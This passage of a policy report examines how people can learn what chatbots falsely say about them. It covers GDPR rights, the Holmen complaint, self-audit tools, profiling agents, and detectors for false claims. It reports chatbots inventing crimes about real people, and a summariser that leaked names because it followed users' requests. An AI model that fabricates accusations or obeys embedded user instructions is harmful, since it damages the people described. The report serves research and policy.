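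Developers that use the exception must still publish details of their sources, and the EDPB recommends a searchable list of the domains and web addresses they scraped. Someone could use such a list to find out that a developer had collected an article about them. The list would not show what the model generates about them, especially if the model invents it.

#### Access, correction and telling the recipients

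Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller whether it is processing their data and get a copy, normally within a month. The controller must also disclose what it knows about where the data came from. In 2023 the CJEU held that people can ask for the names of those who received their data, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. This list of recipients resembles the American inquiry record, although a controller may not keep it in as orderly a form.

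Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Unlike Laura, a European does not have to name the recipients first.

In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, explains what Article 19 could mean for AI developers. It recommends that developers who share a training dataset track who downloads it, so that they can send those people corrections. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's answers. If a provider has kept the conversations, it can identify which accounts received a false claim and could send those users a correction.

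#### Explaining a score

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

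In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation. The court suggested that a controller could explain how different data would have changed the result.

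Such an explanation could help someone in Laura's position more than a stock reason from an American lender. If a company told her that she would have passed without the missed payments on her record, she would know that the record was wrong. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which balances the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

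The duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, even though the phone company had made the refusal. The court had held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. A European job applicant could therefore seek an explanation from a hiring vendor whose score decided the outcome, without having to prove that the vendor resembles a consumer reporting agency. But if a recruiter glances at a chatbot's answer and also reads the application, she has probably made the decision herself, and this right then does not apply.

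#### A proposal to narrow access

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. The changes would let controllers refuse an access request or charge for it if the person was abusing their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that controllers could refuse or delay requests merely by claiming abuse. An official opinion on the proposal would tie refusal to abusive intent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

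The wording matters to anyone considering a defamation claim who wants to know what a chatbot told others about them. A provider could argue that the person was collecting evidence rather than protecting their data. Parliament and the Council had not agreed on the changes by July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that the Irish presidency of the Council was still putting proposals to member states in September.

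### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

The best-known European complaint about a false AI claim comes from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as a killer. He has never held public office or been in the news. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" to find out whether it had any information about him.

When asked about one man, ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. According to a complaint about the answer (noyb, 2025), nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap ChatGPT gave between the boys was close to the real one.

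Other people might not have received the same answer. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and ChatGPT had produced various false stories. The privacy group noyb, which represents him, acknowledged to the BBC that these earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes his greatest fear, that "someone could read this output and believe it is true", though the complaint does not identify anyone who did.

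Holmen first complained to OpenAI, which sent what noyb calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, alleging that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to:

- order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen
- restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation and have it notify everyone who received the output
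- fine OpenAI.

OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint, which concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added online search to improve accuracy. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false information may remain inside the system. It also argues that a warning about possible mistakes does not excuse the error. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that an EDPB task force on ChatGPT had already concluded that such warnings were not enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

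noyb also accuses OpenAI of ignoring the right of access, which it says makes it impossible to find out what data the system contains. But the Holmen complaint alleges only a breach of the accuracy requirement, so a decision on it might not clarify what OpenAI has to disclose.

noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Irish office mainly handled sales. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had nevertheless taken over as lead regulator by 30 June 2025. That is the last event on noyb's case page, which still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, likewise described it in October as a matter before the Irish regulator.

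An earlier noyb complaint, filed in April 2024, does raise the right of access. It began with a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could block the date for certain prompts but could not correct it. That complaint also reached the Irish regulator and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

### What an access request to an AI provider can return

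A credit file exists before anyone asks for it. It has a finite number of entries, and two lenders who order it on the same day see much the same thing. The story about Holmen, by contrast, may not have existed until ChatGPT generated it. If he had sent OpenAI an access request the day before, the company might have truthfully replied that it held nothing about any murder.

In June 2023 a Dutch complainant used the right of access to ask OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training, where it came from and who had received it. Dissatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI sent a copy of the data it held and listed the recipients in October 2024, 16 months after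 the request. When the complainant objected that their data was still hard to access, OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of the complainant's. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training.

The commission treated the case as resolved after the complainant stopped replying. But an email address is a poor way to search for false claims about someone, because a news article about Laura's namesake would contain the name and the conviction but probably not Laura's email address. The record also contains no mention of any search of what ChatGPT had told other users.

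An AI system can store information about people in several places, and an access request would return something different from each.

| Place | What a request could return | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Passages that mention the person | No index by person, and many people share names |
| The model itself | Sample answers to test questions | Answers vary, and no list of possible claims exists |
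| Search index or document store | The pages or documents the system draws on | Another company may control them |
| The person's own account | Their saved conversations and any stored profile | It covers only what they asked themselves |
| Other users' conversations | The claims that strangers actually received | Other users' privacy, deleted chats and shared names |
| An employer's or agency's records | A saved score or summary | The person has to know which organisation to ask |

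#### Training text and the model

CNIL accepts that a developer often can't find one person in a huge training dataset. It suggests asking the person for the addresses of web pages that mention them and checking those against an index of scraped pages. CNIL also recommends that the developer run a list of prepared prompts on the model and give the person examples of any outputs that contain their data. If the developer can't rule out that the model has memorised something, CNIL recommends telling the person so.

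CNIL also allows a developer to ask the person for the prompts that reveal their data. Holmen could supply the question that produced the false answer, but someone who has not discovered the claim would not know which prompts to give.

Regulators disagree about whether a language model contains personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that the Hamburg and Danish authorities argued that a model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words, not personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, so developers must assess whether someone could extract the data. The French regulator, CNIL, considers that large language models trained on public sources generally do contain personal data.

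This dispute has limited bearing on false claims. Even the Hamburg authority accepted that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs. If the model does contain personal data, a search for what it has memorised could still miss an invented murder. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people by checking whether each model rated a true fact about a person as more likely than false alternatives. The models had learned more about people with a larger presence on the web. A test like this can show that a model has memorised Holmen's home town, but nobody would think to check for a murder conviction.

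Invented statements may not always count as personal data. Jansen suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen would probably qualify, because it named a real man and read like a news report, but a short story that happened to use his name might not.

#### Stored conversations and documents

Stored material is much easier to disclose. If a chatbot draws on a collection of documents, the company that runs the collection can search it for a person's name, and CNIL considers access rights technically workable in that case. The difficulty is finding the right company, since a person may blame the model for a claim that came from an employer's own document store.

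Other users' conversations are the most useful source for affected people, because only they show what strangers have read about them. A provider could search them for "Laura Kemp", but it would need more details to tell her apart from other people with that name. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone, though Laura could volunteer her employer and home town. The provider would also have to protect the users' privacy. It could remove their names and send her only the claims, but a question about "my tenant Laura Kemp" would still reveal to her who had asked. No regulator seems to have decided whether the right of access requires such a search.

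### Access for people who suspect nothing

Relying on access leaves the work to the affected person, who may suspect nothing. Holmen happened to be curious, but Binns would have had no reason to send an access request to a clickbait website he had never heard of. Even if a right of access covered every AI system, people would have to choose which providers to ask, and ask again whenever a model changed.

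Defenders of access can point out that people have to do much less under the credit system. Laura can order a free report without suspecting an error, and a single website covers the three largest agencies. The inquiry record shows her who has been reading the file. Because the file is stored, credit monitoring services can watch it for her and send an alert when a new account or inquiry appears. For people who sign up, the right of access then becomes a form of notice.

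In Norway and Sweden, a credit agency that releases a report on a private person generally has to send that person a copy without being asked, and tell them who requested the report. Holmen would have received a letter if a lender had bought a credit report on him, but no one would have had to tell him if a neighbour had asked ChatGPT about him and been told, falsely, that he had murdered his children.

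A similar system for chatbots would be harder to build. Credit agencies know who their customers are and why they want a report, whereas a chatbot's user may give no reason for asking about someone. Disclosing users' names could also put them in danger, for example when a woman asks whether her former partner has a record of violence. The provider could tell him only the date and the claim, but he might still guess who had asked. The provider could also confuse him with someone of the same name and send the claim to a stranger.

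A hiring vendor avoids most of these problems. It has the applicant's email address from the application, and it knows which employer received the score and for which job. A vendor such as Eightfold could give each applicant a page that lists every score and the employer that saw it, much as a credit file lists inquiries. Someone who had applied to ten employers could then check all ten scores at once, including those sent to employers that never replied.

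## Finding claims by questioning the model

Laura Kemp can't make a chatbot's provider search other users' conversations for her name, but she can do a self-audit by asking the chatbot the questions that a landlord or recruiter might ask about her. Arve Hjalmar Holmen did the simplest kind when he asked ChatGPT who he was. A self-audit requires no legal right and no help from the provider. But it works only on systems that the public can query, so it can't reveal an employer's score for Laura or a Home Office summary of an asylum interview.

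### How WikiMem tests for an association

WikiMem, the method behind Staufer's test of 15 models on 200 people, measures the probability a model assigns to a particular statement, whereas an open question shows only what the model happens to generate that time. It uses more than 5,000 sentence templates, each with a gap for a name and a gap for a value. The templates cover 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions.

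Suppose someone wants to know whether a model associates Laura with Leeds. They give it the sentence "Laura Kemp lives in Leeds" and read off the probability it assigns. That number means little alone, because a model may rate London as a likely home for anybody. WikiMem therefore compares Laura with scrambled versions of her name, such as "Laura Pemk". If P(v | name) is the probability of value v after a given name, the score is roughly:

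score(v) = log P(v | Laura Kemp) − average of log P(v | scrambled name)

The full formula also includes a term for the generic phrase "this person", but it cancels out at the weight Staufer chose. If the model gives Leeds a probability of 2% after Laura's name and 1% after the scrambled names, Leeds scores log 2, or about 0.69. If London gets 10% in both cases, it scores zero. Leeds therefore ranks higher, although London is five times as probable after Laura's name.

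Staufer tested five properties: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each, he used 11 wordings and ranked the true value against 100 false ones taken from other people's records. Only half of the 200 people were well known, but all had Wikidata entries, which most people lack.

The results depended heavily on how he counted. Under a strict count that required an association to hold across wordings, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had learned 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. Some of that increase is luck, since a model that ranked the values at random would put the true one first at least once in 11 tries about 10% of the time. But most of it suggests that a model can produce a fact under one wording and fail to under another.

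### Adapting the test to commercial models

WikiMem needs the probability of a sentence that the tester wrote. Companies such as OpenAI reveal probabilities only for text that their models generate, if they reveal any. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, describe a browser tool called LMP2 that works around this by having the model complete a word:

1. The user enters their full name, picks three of 50 attributes and types in the true values.
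2. The tool cuts each true value to its first two characters and adds 20 random two-character fragments.
3. It puts every fragment into five differently worded sentences, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks the model to complete the last word.
4. It counts the completions, adjusts for what the model would give for an unspecified person, and shows the five leading values with a confidence score.

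One attribute with one true value takes 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 queries, so checking all 50 attributes on a single model would take 5,250. The confidence score measures how much the completions agree, not whether they are right. Many models confidently gave "ambidextrous" for people's handedness and "+1" for their phone numbers.

Staufer and Morehouse tested the method on eight models, three open and five commercial, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented people. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, but most models also made some confident guesses about the invented ones. Only Ministral 8B, a small model, had almost no confidence in any of its guesses about them.

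The researchers then recruited EU residents through a site that pays people to take part in research. In a survey of 155 of them, 60% wanted to try such a tool. Another 303 people from 19 countries used the tool, with GPT-4o as the only model. GPT-4o's top guess was correct 45% of the time, and its accuracy was at least 60% on 11 of the 50 attributes.

That figure of 11 is less alarming than it sounds. One of the attributes is the number of people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who chose it, presumably by answering zero. Another is awards received, which it got right for two people out of three.

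| Attribute | People who tested it | Correct leading guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 |
| Native language | 56 | 43 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 |
| Occupation | 30 | 2 |
| Height | 47 | 0 |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0 |
| Criminal convictions | 3 | 1 |

Participants felt that 87% of the outputs did not violate their privacy, but 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct generated personal data. The sample was mostly young and male, so these percentages may not hold for the general public.

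Survey respondents were most concerned about a model producing their phone number, home or medical condition, yet fewer than 3% of the tool's users tested their phone number or a medical condition. Only three of 303 checked for criminal convictions. A tool meant to find damaging claims should probably test for them by default instead of letting people choose what to check.

### Whether a correct guess shows knowledge

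A model that correctly gives Laura's native language as English may have learned it from a page about her, or only learned that most Lauras speak English. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell which from the output alone.

Some of the LMP2 results suggest that GPT-4o had learned about individual participants. It was right about 61% of the attributes that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% of the rest. It also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes, which it would have missed if it had always guessed the most common answer.

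Other explanations fit these results at least as well. Sex or gender was the most popular attribute and among the easiest to guess from a name. Most people who chose it said this information about them was online, which could account for much of the gap. A name can also help the model guess eye colour, because eye colour varies by region and names often indicate where someone's family comes from. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name gave away their background and 28% for those who thought it did not. The tool also gave the model a hint. If a participant had entered "blue", some of the sentences ended in "bl". The adjustment for an unspecified person should remove part of this effect.

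GPT-4o did badly on facts that a name can't reveal. It got the occupation right for two people out of 30, although 25 of the 30 said theirs could be found online. If it had recognised individuals, it should also have been more accurate for people with rare names, but its accuracy was about 46% for them and 50% for people with common names. So GPT-4o seems to have had very little information about most participants. But for famous people, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave full dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, while a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 tries.

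This distinction affects what Laura can do next, though it makes little difference to a landlord who reads a false claim about her. If the model has learned a false statement from a particular web page, she can try to get the page corrected. If the model tends to invent crimes for unfamiliar names, there is no page to correct, and the model probably does the same to other people.

She can test for this by asking the same questions about invented names. If the model also attributes convictions to them, the claim reflects a general tendency of the model, not something it has learned about her. Asking the model how it knows is less reliable. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that models' reports of whether they recognised someone did not reflect what they could recall. *The Personalization Mirage* sorts claims about a person into those the evidence states,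 reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. Laura could label the answers this way herself, since she knows which claims are true.

### What newer models recall

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, though the Home Office's tool was still using it in 2026. Li and Shi's study is more recent and much broader. They asked 36 models, without web search, about 4,685 people, organisations and works, with a short description of each, such as a person's job and field. A model earned credit only for a correct, specific fact that could not be guessed from the name or description.

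On average, 40% of the models recognised a working researcher and 55% recognised a computer science professor. Only 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 9% recognised a listed contributor to GPT-5's system card, the document describing the model's safety tests. For invented people, the average was 2% or less. Even the least recognised real people were accomplished professionals, so the typical model probably recalls nothing specific about a private person like Laura.

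A model can still make false claims about someone it does not recognise. Li and Shi's score is the same whether a model answers "unknown" or invents a biography, because in both cases it does not recognise the person. Holmen would have scored close to zero on a test like this, yet ChatGPT described him as a murderer. A self-audit for notification has to look for false claims, which requires different questions from a test of what the model has learned.

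The same problem affects In the Weights, a popular website built by Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson. According to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, the site asks several models who a person is and combines the answers into a strength score. Two of The Decoder's journalists scored 175 and 262, while names such as Mozart got the top score of 996. beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* lists 13 models the site uses, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The blog post *Do AI models know who you are?* (2026) describes the site as an experiment, not a benchmark. A low score would mean that models rarely recognise Laura, but they could still make false claims about her.

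### How many times to ask

Because a chatbot's answers vary, Laura would have to ask the same question many times to be fairly sure of seeing a particular false claim. If the claim appears in a fraction q of the answers and she asks k times in separate conversations, her chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^k. This is the same formula as for readers who might tell her about a claim, except that k counts her own attempts.

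If the claim appears in one answer in a hundred, she needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. She would also have to try different wordings and systems. The last column assumes 20 prompts on each of five systems.

| Share of answers with the claim | Attempts per prompt for a 95% chance | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 299,500 |

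At one query a minute, 29,900 queries would take Laura about 500 hours. Software could send them much faster, but each query would cost money, and the total would add up if many people wanted checks. At 150 words each, the answers would come to about 4.5 million words, more than a person could reasonably read, so another model would have to pick out the suspicious ones, and it would make mistakes too.

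These totals are for the worst case, in which only one of the 20 prompts produces the claim. If all 20 produced it equally often, 15 attempts at each would be enough, or 1,500 queries across the five systems. But she can't know in advance how many of the prompts produce it, and if only one does, 15 attempts at each would give her just a 14% chance of seeing it.

The more often other people ask about her, the rarer the claims she should look for. Suppose strangers ask these systems about her 50 times a year. A claim that appears in 10% of answers will almost certainly reach at least one of them that year. The chance is about 40% for a claim that appears in 1% of answers, and about 5% for one that appears in 0.1%. For a private person, the 2,900-query check would therefore catch the claims most likely to cause harm. It could easily miss a claim that appears in 1% of answers, since 29 attempts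 at the right prompt have only a 25% chance of producing it. A celebrity would need a more thorough check, because even a very rare answer reaches someone when millions of people ask.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeated questions in one conversation are not, because earlier answers become part of the model's input. LMP2 does not estimate q. It sets the model's randomness to zero to make results repeatable, so it shows the model's most likely completions and can miss a claim that appears in one in a hundred ordinary answers.

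Scoring sentences, as WikiMem does, would avoid thousands of attempts. A charity could take a fixed list of serious accusations, such as theft, fraud and sexual offences, and score each one for Laura's name and for invented names. Nobody would have to guess that a model might describe her as a murderer. A high score would justify a closer look, although it would not prove that the model would produce the accusation when someone asks about her. Commercial providers could run the test themselves, but they do not offer such scores for sentences that outsiders write, so the charity could test only open models.

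### What else changes the answer

Even 29,900 queries cover only the conditions under which Laura asks. A landlord may word the question differently, and a small change in wording can change the answer. "Who is Laura Kemp?" might produce a harmless answer where "Has Laura Kemp ever been in trouble with the law?" produces an invented conviction. Laura will miss what a suspicious landlord sees if she asks only neutral questions, but asking only leading ones may turn up claims that nobody else would receive, and a provider can object that she provoked them.

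Adding details to the question has a similar drawback. Laura shares her name with other people, so she might ask about "Laura Kemp from Leeds". Staufer and colleagues warn that such details can steer a model towards stereotypes. When Staufer added true facts about a person to the WikiMem sentences, the models became less likely to rank the correct value first. Laura may therefore miss a claim with a detailed question that she would have found by using only her name.

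Testing more languages and locations multiplies the number of queries. LMP2's questions are only in English, although many of its users lived in Poland and Portugal, where a landlord would probably ask in Polish or Portuguese. A system that searches the web can return different pages in different countries. If Laura tested two languages from three locations, her 29,900 queries would become 179,400.

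A chatbot may also draw on what it has stored about the user. If Laura asks from her own account, the answer can reflect her earlier conversations, which a recruiter's account does not contain. She can reduce this effect by logging out or using a fresh account, and by starting a new conversation each time, but she still can't reproduce a recruiter's history.

Web search makes a self-audit go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the tracking company Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit in its searches, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Willison tried to find out whether OpenAI had changed the model's instructions, but couldn't. If someone has repeated a false claim on Reddit, as happened to Wolf River Electric, a change like this could make the claim disappear from a chatbot's answers or come back.

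Model updates have the same effect on claims that come from training. For example, Starbuck could not have inferred anything about Gemini from a clean result for Bard. One round a month would take 358,800 queries a year. Laura could avoid most of these by running a small check each month and a full one only after a major update, if the provider announces it.

For these reasons, a self-audit is much better at finding a claim than at ruling one out. One saved answer proves that a system can produce the claim. To make the answer more useful in a complaint, Staufer and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, the model version, the time and the number of queries.

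### Services that already send alerts

People can already pay for credit monitoring, or have Google email them when their name appears on a new web page. Companies can pay to track what chatbots write about their brands.

| Service | What it checks | How often | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit monitoring | New accounts, inquiries and other changes in a credit file | Usually daily | The subscriber, a bank or an advertiser, or a company that has leaked the person's data | Anything outside the file, and sometimes files at other agencies |
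| Google Alerts | New search results for a chosen phrase | As they appear, daily or weekly | Google | Generated answers and pages that Google has not indexed |
| Google's "Results about you" | Search results that contain the person's contact details, such as a home address | Continuing checks after sign-up | Google | False claims that appear without those details |
| Tracking of AI answers | Chatbots' answers to a chosen set of prompts | Often daily | Mostly companies | Other wordings, rare answers and other users' conversations |

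The first three services are cheap to run because they only have to detect changes in stored files and pages. A service that tracks chatbots has to keep generating new answers, which may not include the claim.

None of the first three would have warned Ashley MacIsaac, because Google's summary could call him a sex offender even if no page did. Alerts of this kind will probably cover a shrinking share of what people read. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio discussion from May 2026, describes a new Google search bar that returns AI-written answers instead of links.

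Commercial tracking comes closest to what an affected person needs. It might well have helped Wolf River, whose customers kept seeing claims about a lawsuit when they searched for the company. But a service that asks each question once a day would need 299 days to have a 95% chance of catching a claim that appears in 1% of answers, and the model would probably have changed by then. The subscriber also has to choose the prompts. A company knows roughly what its customers ask, but Laura may not know what a former neighbour or a prospective employer types about her.

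A trade union, charity or regulator could offer a similar service to individuals. It could write one set of prompts for everybody, including prompts about the serious accusations that people avoid testing, and rerun the set after each major update. It would also see patterns that no single person could. If a model invented convictions for 30 of 1,000 members, the organisation could report the problem to the provider as a fault in the system and warn all 30.

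### When a stranger runs the audit

A stalker or a nosy employer would ask the same questions about Laura that she asks about herself. LMP2 makes users promise not to look up other people, but that will not stop someone who wants to. Someone could enter a colleague's name and get a guess at their sexual orientation. A correct guess could expose a gay colleague, and the user may believe even a wrong one because the tool shows it with percentages and a confidence score.

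Questioning a model's memory is a poor way to profile a private person, though, because there is usually little to find. AI agents that search the web are far more effective. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 30 consenting computer scientists, starting with only each person's name and affiliation.

| Method | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
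| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. Models without web search got almost nothing right. Researchers have an unusually large online presence, but a second test on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds gave similar results. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers judged 92% of its findings correct.

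This weakens the case for keeping self-audit tools from the public, because anyone determined to profile Laura already has a better method. A self-audit that tests only a model's memory would also miss the long profile of her that a landlord could get from a web-searching agent. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven errors, while the human experts made none.

The same agent can help the person it describes. Three-quarters of the volunteers learned of information that somebody had published without their consent, and Chen and colleagues helped some of them get the original pages removed. A public tool that ran the agent on any name would also help stalkers, so its operator would have good reason to check users' identities first. But an identity check can't fully separate Laura from her namesakes. Even if the operator confirmed that she is a Laura Kemp, her results might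 include the other woman's unpaid credit card. She would need to see that entry, because a landlord could mistake it for hers, but showing it to her would expose the other woman's debts to a stranger.

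## Monitoring by the provider

A self-audit can only sample what a chatbot might tell strangers about Laura Kemp. The provider has the answers that strangers actually receive, so it could screen them automatically and notify the people they describe. No AI provider seems to do this yet. The best evidence on whether it would work comes from tools for related tasks, such as removing names from documents or finding faces in videos.

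Suppose Laura applies to rent a flat in Leeds. The landlord asks a chatbot about her, and it answers that she has a conviction for theft. To notify her, the provider's system would have to:

1. detect that "Laura Kemp" is a person's name
2. decide which Laura Kemp the answer is about
3. recognise that a theft conviction is a consequential claim
4. check the claim against sources, if the provider wants to notify people only of false claims
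5. group the answer with others that make the same claim about her
6. find a way to reach her
7. send the notice.

### Recognising a name

Language models can miss rare names that resemble other terms. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on two-sentence texts. GPT-5 found 97% of popular American first names, but only 72% of about 12,000 rarer real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. It found just 12% of the names that resemble minerals, such as the surname Adomite, which is one letter different from adamite.

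Newer models do better, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash finding 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names when the researchers tested them later. The names were also deliberately hard, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a sample that models often got wrong. But the errors probably affect the same people repeatedly. A detector that misses Ms Adomite's name today is likely to miss it next month, so she could go without every notice while Laura receives hers.

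A user's requests to the chatbot could also mislead a detector that reads the conversation. Anthropic's Clio tool uses Claude models to summarise people's conversations with Claude, with instructions to leave out names. Pham and colleagues ran Clio's published instructions on simulated conversations, and 3.9% of the summaries included an ambiguous name. This rose to 18.2% when the user had asked the chatbot to keep that unusual word intact, because the summariser sometimes followed the request too.

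### Deciding which person it is

The name "Laura Kemp" in an answer does not show which Laura Kemp the answer is about. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes how several people can share a name and how one person can go by several names. *When Names Cross Scripts* included five pairs of historical figures with identical names. All five models tested got every pair wrong when they saw only the names. With the surrounding passages, one model got four pairs right and declined to answer on the fifth.

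Context is less helpful when the two people have similar lives. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) asked two Claude models whether 372 pairs of similar author names in transport research belonged to the same person. The models saw paper titles, journals and shared co-authors, but gave the same verdict on only 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident that seven pairs matched, but one of those pairs was two different Korean researchers who had worked with the same people. Simpler methods had already failed to settle these 372 pairs, so the error rate for all names would be lower. But a chatbot's answer about Laura may contain much less detail than a list of publications.

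A system that knows about only one Laura Kemp may also attribute claims about other Laura Kemps to her. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), an AI agent in a virtual world answered questions about other people there. When it had only the speaker's profile, it discussed the wrong person on about 29% of turns. With both people's profiles, this fell to 6.5% for one model and 8.6% for another. The task was different, but the result suggests that a provider should collect some information about Laura's namesakes before deciding that a claim is about her. The provider would then hold data on people who never asked for notices.

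Sometimes an AI answer merges two people, as apparently happened when one attributed another person's convictions to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this entity conflation. A system that traced the convictions to their source would have notified the offender, who already knew about them, instead of MacIsaac.

### Deciding whether the claim is serious and false

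Many providers already screen chatbot responses for harmful content with classifiers called guard models. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of harmful responses these models catch while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless ones. The best model caught 64.2% on a test of financial, medical and legal content, and the best average across five public tests was 32.0%. Guard models look for problems such as violence and fraud, so a classifier built to find claims about people might do better. But a detector that catches 90% of false claims with a 1% false alarm rate would be a considerable improvement on existing guard models.

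It can also be hard to say what the classifier should flag. The defamation scenarios in *SafePyramid* (2026), a test for guard models, include a comic press release about a politician's scandal, an exposé based on anonymous tips and a letter demanding that a blogger remove rumours of adultery. The letter has to repeat the accusation, but it is meant to stop the rumours from spreading. The accusation also comes from the user, not the model. A provider could reasonably limit notices to claims that its model added, which would leave out most complaints, reviews and legal letters that users ask the model to draft.

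If the provider wants to notify people only of false claims, it also needs a fact-checker. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude with web search on paraphrased Wikipedia passages containing planted errors. Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged names, dates and other details. The paper also tested probes, which are trained detectors that need much less compute and read the model's internal activity as it generates each word. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the probes caught about 70% of invented details.

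The result also depends on which sources the checker uses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked generated biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that a web search supported. Most people have no Wikipedia article, and the web may contain almost nothing about them.

For people like Laura, how the checker treats claims that nobody can verify may therefore matter more than how accurate it is. Obeso and colleagues counted details without enough evidence as invented. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) used a checker instructed to mark unverifiable claims as true. The system would flag both Laura's real job and her invented conviction under the first rule, and neither under the second.

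### Why almost all the alarms would be false

Even a very good detector of false consequential claims would produce mostly false alarms, because such claims are probably rare. Suppose a provider's systems generate one billion outputs that name people, and 1 in 10,000 contains a false consequential claim. Then 100,000 outputs contain such a claim and 999.9 million do not.

A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 90,000 of the false claims. If it had a 1% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 10 million of the other outputs. The share of its alarms that are right would be:

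90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 9,999,000) ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alarm in 112 would be right. Even if false claims were ten times as common, only 8% of alarms would be right. Raising sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because false alarms would still outnumber real cases by about 100 to 1. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

The provider could instead add a second check, wait until a claim has appeared several times, or notify people of all serious claims. The table shows the effect of each option under the assumptions explained below it.

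| Design | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.9% |
| Second detector, equally good and independent | 81,000 | 99,990 | 45% |
| Second check as accurate as Claude with web search | 72,540 | 1,579,842 | 4.4% |
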